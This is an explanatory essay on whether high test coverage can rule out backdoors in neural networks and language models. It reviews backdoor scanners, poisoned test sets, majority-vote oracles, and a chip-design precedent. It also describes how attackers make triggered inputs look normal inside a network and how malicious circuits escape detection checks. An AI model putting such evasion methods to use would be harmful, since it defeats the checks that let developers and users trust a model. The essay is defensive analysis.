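Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on a model's tendency to memorise poisoned training examples. It lets the model generate text freely and looks for traces of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

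The scanner may struggle when the trigger is a theme or tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it.

BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. If the model follows one of them with the same continuation whatever the prompt, that continuation may be the planted output. This avoids searching directly for the trigger, which tends to be unstable in language models.

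A search can make a model misbehave without finding its backdoor. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, three gradient-based prompt search methods found general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Ranking a list of candidate phrases by how often each one caused the bad behaviour identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but this method requires the list to include the trigger.

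## The argument from high coverage to no hidden trigger, premise by premise

The argument that a high coverage score is evidence against a backdoor has five steps:

1. The tests reached high structural coverage.
2. A backdoor would need structure that ordinary inputs leave uncovered.
3. Tests that covered the structure have therefore set off any backdoor.
4. The oracle would then have flagged the output as wrong.
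5. It flagged nothing, so there is no backdoor.

The argument works for the secret branch that waits for 0xdeadbeef, as long as someone checks every output against a requirement. For a neural network, step 1 is too easy to satisfy, because testers can choose a threshold at which nearly any test suite scores 100%. They could avoid this by choosing a demanding threshold before they run the tests, but the rest of the argument is harder to fix.

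### Whether a backdoor needs neurons of its own

If a network misreads a stop sign only when the sign has a yellow square on it, something inside the network must respond to the square. If each neuron responds to its own feature of the input, as Pei and colleagues expected, one neuron might learn to detect yellow squares. Tests without yellow squares would leave that neuron inactive, so it would show up as a gap in coverage. The pruning experiments found that some backdoors do depend on such neurons.

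However, the square only has to change the combination of activations, and no single neuron has to output an unusual value. In the four-neuron network, for example, the trigger kept every neuron within its usual range. A branch in a program is different, because its statements run only when its condition is true. In a network, Usman and colleagues write, "every test exercises almost every neuron", and the behaviour changes because the neurons output different values.

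Those weights were an artificial choice, and in the simplest attacks, the attacker only poisons the training data and cannot decide which neurons will carry the backdoor. But an attacker who runs the training, for instance as a cloud provider, has much more control. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that make triggered inputs look normal inside the network. The Wasserstein backdoor uses a second network to produce the triggers, and training keeps the activations on triggered inputs close to those on ordinary ones. Adaptive Blend leaves the correct label on some triggered training images and hides random parts of the trigger.

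Both attacks are aimed at defences that look for unusual clusters of activations, not at coverage criteria. But a trigger that hardly changes the activations also gives a coverage criterion little to detect. Step 2 is therefore true of only some backdoors.

### Exercising a part without meeting the condition

Suppose the backdoor does have its own detector neuron. In a program, the statements inside the secret branch run only if the input is 0xdeadbeef. But a neuron responds by degrees, so a test can cover the detector without activating it strongly enough to change the network's answer. A threshold set exactly where the answer changes would solve the problem for this neuron, but the tester doesn't know where that is.

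A backdoor may also require several things at once, while the tests exercise each of them separately. This can defeat coverage even when engineers can read the design. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, give an example from chip design, where engineers describe circuits in a kind of program code. Their circuit passes on either a harmless value, "good", or a harmful one, "attack", depending on two control bits:

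- X is "good" if the first bit is 0, and "attack" if it is 1.
- Y is "good" if the second bit is 0, and "attack" if it is 1.
- The output is X if the first bit is 0, and Y if it is 1.

| First bit | Second bit | X | Y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | good | good | good |
| 0 | 1 | good | attack | good |
| 1 | 0 | attack | good | good |
| 1 | 1 | attack | attack | attack |

Tests for the first three rows run every line and take both branches of each of the three decisions. They also satisfy MC/DC, because each decision depends on only one condition. But these tests omit the last row, the only one that produces the attack. MC/DC would have required that row if the designer had written "both bits are 1" as a single decision, but splitting the check across several decisions removes the requirement.

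### A precedent from chip design

Hicks and colleagues used this example to reject code coverage as a defence and proposed a stricter check. They were concerned about a rogue designer who adds a circuit that, for instance, gives an ordinary program full control of the processor after a secret sequence of instructions. The circuit must not affect any results during the verification tests, or the engineers might notice it. The check, called unused circuit identification, therefore looks for circuitry that made no difference in any test:

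1. List every pair of signals in which data can flow from one to the other, directly or through other signals.
2. Run the verification tests and compare the two signals in each pair at every step, allowing for delays.
3. Drop a pair from the list as soon as its signals differ, because the circuitry between them has evidently had an effect.
4. Flag the pairs that remain. A plain wire in place of the circuitry between them would have given the same test results.

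In the example with two control bits, the first three tests eliminate every pair except "good" and the output. Those two are equal in all three tests, so the check flags the circuitry between them, which contains the attack.

Hicks and colleagues planted three attacks in the design of a real processor, Leon3, and ran three sets of verification tests:

| What the attack does | Pairs at the start | Pairs flagged after the tests | Flagged pairs that belong to the attack |
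|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an ordinary program full privileges | 3,046 | 39 | 1 |
| Lets a program read and write any memory address | 3,098 | 46 | 8 |
| Starts hidden code inside the processor | 3,051 | 39 | 1 |

Each design had 38 false alarms, but the engineers did not need to identify them because their system removed all the flagged circuitry. Whenever the processor would have used a removed circuit, software carried out the instruction instead. This stopped all three attacks and slowed programs by less than 2% on average.

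A year later, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) showed in *Defeating UCI* that a malicious circuit can escape the check by being active during ordinary tests while its harmful behaviour stays hidden. They also point out that adding tests weakens the check. An extra test can only remove pairs from the list, which reduces false alarms but may also clear a pair that belongs to an attack. Extra tests can still help, because any of them might trigger the attack and expose it through a wrong result.

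Neural network coverage has the same weakness. Extra tests can raise the score, and so remove reasons for suspicion, without getting closer to the trigger. The chip engineers also had a readable design and a specification of what every instruction should do, which testers of neural networks lack.

### Where the expected outputs come from

Even if a test sets off the backdoor, an oracle, whether a person or a program, has to recognise that the output is wrong. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, in *Better Testing Through Oracle Selection (NIER Track)*, observe that testers put much more effort into choosing inputs than into choosing an oracle. In aviation, the expected output comes from a requirement, but for a neural network it usually comes from a label, the answer to a similar input, or other networks.

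Labels are the most direct source of expected answers for the test oracle. If an honest person has labelled a picture of a stop sign bearing a yellow square as "stop", a wrong answer from the network is obvious. But Pei and colleagues note that developers often create a test set by splitting one dataset at random. If an attacker poisoned the dataset before the split, the triggered test pictures carry the attacker's labels too. For example, if the attacker poisoned 1% of 70,000 pictures and the developers set aside 10,000 for testing, about 100 test pictures would contain the trigger. If the backdoor works, the network's answers to those pictures match the attacker's labels, so the tests pass even though they cover whatever the trigger activates.

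Correct labels don't help if none of the labelled pictures contains the trigger. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that good results on held-out pictures cannot rule out that a network has learned a shortcut, such as recognising ships by the water around them, because test pictures are hardly ever a random sample of everything the network could encounter. They allow exceptions, such as all the X-rays a hospital takes in a year, provided X-rays don't change much from year to year.

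Even a random sample would not rule out a backdoor. It shows how often the network makes mistakes on the pictures it normally receives, but an attacker can deliberately present the trigger once the network is in use.

Testers can avoid labelling new inputs by assuming that an altered input keeps its original's correct answer if the distance between the two is within a set limit. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) do this in *testRNN*, a tool for networks that process sequences. The limit may exclude a conspicuous trigger, but raising it enough to include the trigger can also admit inputs whose correct answer has changed. For example, in a digit picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, adding a white 3-by-3 square to a black area changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of √9 = 3. Erasing nine white pixels changes it by the same distance, and could open the top of a 9 and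 make it look like a 4.

The comparison can also fail if the original already contains the trigger and the alteration leaves it intact. The network then gives the attacker's answer to both, so a tester who compares the two answers will find no difference.

Pei and colleagues use other networks as the oracle. If one driving network steers left and the others steer right on the same picture, at least one of them is probably wrong. For retraining, they label each picture with the majority's answer. They acknowledge that this method cannot find mistakes that all the networks share, but they consider such mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently.

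The assumption that separately trained networks won't make the same mistake is reasonable for accidental errors, but not for poisoned data that several developers use. Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five tasks. The three digit recognisers, for example, all learned from MNIST. If an attacker had poisoned that dataset, all three could have learned the same trigger and agreed on the wrong answer. A majority vote would then have given triggered pictures the attacker's label.

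Comparison can work very well when some of the networks are clean. Jia and colleagues propose that a customer send parts of the same training job to several cloud providers and compare the results. Honest providers should return similar networks, while one that also trains a backdoor should return a noticeably different one. In an experiment in which half the providers inserted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of them. It assumes that the providers do not collude or insert identical backdoors, and that the customer's dataset is not poisoned. If the dataset is poisoned, honest providers will all train the same backdoor into their networks, and the results will look alike.

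*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) applies a similar idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. The method generates inputs on which the participants' networks give different outputs, then looks for outliers. A poisoned network stands out only if enough of the others lack its backdoor.

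*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes methods that compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, and warns that these methods alone cannot show whether a change is a backdoor. For example, a model that developers had fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably look much like one with a backdoor about whales, so telling them apart also requires knowing what the developers intended.

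### Tests generated to raise the score

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and use the coverage score to check those tests. Tools for neural networks often reverse this order. Pei and colleagues' program, for example, alters pictures to activate uncovered neurons. No requirement applies to the new pictures, so the tester has to rely on a comparison.

In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared tests generated to satisfy a coverage criterion with random test suites of the same size in ordinary software. They used seven systems, including four from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, and made 250 faulty versions of each. On the Rockwell Collins systems, tests generated for condition coverage, decision coverage or MC/DC did worse than random tests, finding up to 40.6% fewer faults when the oracle checked only the outputs.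 On the other three systems, generated tests did as well as random ones or better, but they often missed more than half of the faults.

A fourth criterion, Observable MC/DC, generally matched or outperformed random testing. It requires each condition's effect to reach a point where the oracle can observe it. Sign-sign coverage of a neural network has no such requirement.

Gay and colleagues recommend using coverage as a supplement to other tests rather than as a target. Huang, Sun and colleagues designed testRNN with similar advice in mind, to avoid what they call "gaming against criteria". The tool does not aim its tests at uncovered parts. But users can tell it to stop once the suite reaches a chosen coverage level, so coverage can still become the target.

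### How far a high score should lower suspicion

A weak argument can still provide some evidence. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much. Suppose that 1% of networks have a backdoor and that 95% of clean networks reach the target score. A fifth of backdoors prevent ordinary inputs from reaching it, and the rest have no effect on the score. Out of 10,000 networks:

| | Reach the target | Miss the target | Total |
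|---|---|---|---|
| Clean networks | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Networks with a backdoor | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Of the 9,481 networks that reach the target, 76 (about 0.8%) have a backdoor, so a high score lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.8%. If backdoors did not affect the score, 95 of the 100 backdoored networks would reach the target, and the probability would stay at 1%.

Missing the coverage target is more informative than meeting it. It raises the probability of a hidden trigger, but only to 24 in 519, or 4.6%.

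If a share *s* of backdoors prevents a high score, reaching that score multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 1 − *s*, regardless of the percentage of clean networks that reach it. Lowering the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.1% would therefore require about 90% of backdoors to prevent a high score.

The published experiments involve too few networks to estimate *s*. Its value would also change if buyers began to rely on coverage, because attackers could measure the score themselves and release only networks that reached the target. Sturton and colleagues similarly assume that a rogue chip designer cannot choose the verification tests but may know exactly what they contain.

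Passing the tests is separate evidence, and it can be much stronger. The backdoor in the four-neuron network makes about one random test in 470 give a wrong answer, so 1,000 random tests would all pass only about 12% of the time. If we initially gave this backdoor a 1% probability, passing them all would lower it to 0.12%. But this evidence comes from the number of tests and a reliable oracle, and it would be just as strong if nobody had measured coverage. Passing random tests provides practically no evidence against a trigger that they almost never contain.

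### Stronger criteria, or several together

Combining criteria strengthens the argument only if they provide at least partly independent evidence. Usman and colleagues suggest that developers favour test suites, and even networks, that score highly on several criteria. Suppose that high scores on three criteria each multiply the odds of a backdoor by 0.8. If the evidence is independent, together they multiply the odds by 0.8³ = 0.512, and a 1% probability of a backdoor falls to about 0.5%. If the same fifth of backdoors lowers all three scores, the probability falls only to 0.8%, however many such criteria the tester adds. The real figure is probably closer to 0.8%, because many of the criteria correlate with one another and respond to the same kind of backdoor, one with unusually active neurons.

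A stricter criterion, such as one that counts combinations of neurons, might be sensitive to more backdoors, but ordinary inputs would leave many combinations uncovered in clean networks too. If only one clean network in 1,000 could reach the target, a high score might be impressive, but testers would rarely see one.

Sturton and colleagues also considered several natural extensions of the chip check, such as including control signals or looking for circuitry that a single gate could replace, but they found malicious circuits that escaped each one. They think the underlying problem is that tests don't fully specify what a circuit should do. Anyone who proposes a new check should therefore state which class of malicious circuits it covers and why covering that class is enough.

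They are more optimistic about formal verification, which proves that a design meets a specification. Verifying an entire processor is too difficult, but verifying only the part that grants full privileges would have exposed their backdoor. The closest equivalent for a neural network is to have a solver search a defined set of inputs for wrong answers. This can prove that the set contains no trigger, which no coverage score can do, but so far it is practical only for small networks or narrow questions.

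### Legitimate uses of a coverage gap

If a neuron never activates during testing, developers have reason to investigate what would activate it. They can also prune it, as Usman and colleagues suggest. They don't need to know whether the neuron is part of a backdoor, just as Hicks and colleagues removed flagged circuits without finding out which ones belonged to an attack. If the pruned neuron was a backdoor's only detector for a yellow square, removing it disables the backdoor.

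Pruning a neuron that the test set didn't activate can remove one the network needs to recognise a rare but genuine road sign. Nothing takes over that neuron's work, and the same test set is unlikely to reveal the loss. The chip engineers avoided this risk because their software could do the work of any circuit they had removed by mistake.

A low coverage score can also be a sign that the tests leave out some kinds of input. Usman and colleagues compared suites of 800 digit pictures and found that accuracy was 97.00% on a suite containing only one digit and 96.60% on a suite containing all ten, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the first suite was missing nine digits. The suite with all ten digits had the highest coverage under 11 of the 14 settings they tried. A developer who sees a low score can look for the missing kinds of input, add examples with trustworthy labels, and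 measure again.

The counts their tool keeps for each neuron also help here. If only one picture in 10,000 activates a neuron, the developer can look at that picture.

Coverage can also help an automated search move further from ordinary inputs. In three experiments, Pei and colleagues searched for altered images of digits on which their networks disagreed, with and without also trying to activate new neurons. When the search also tried to activate new neurons, the images differed from the originals by 7% to 30% more on average, but it found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. A developer who wants varied errors rather than many versions of the same one may find this trade-off worthwhile.
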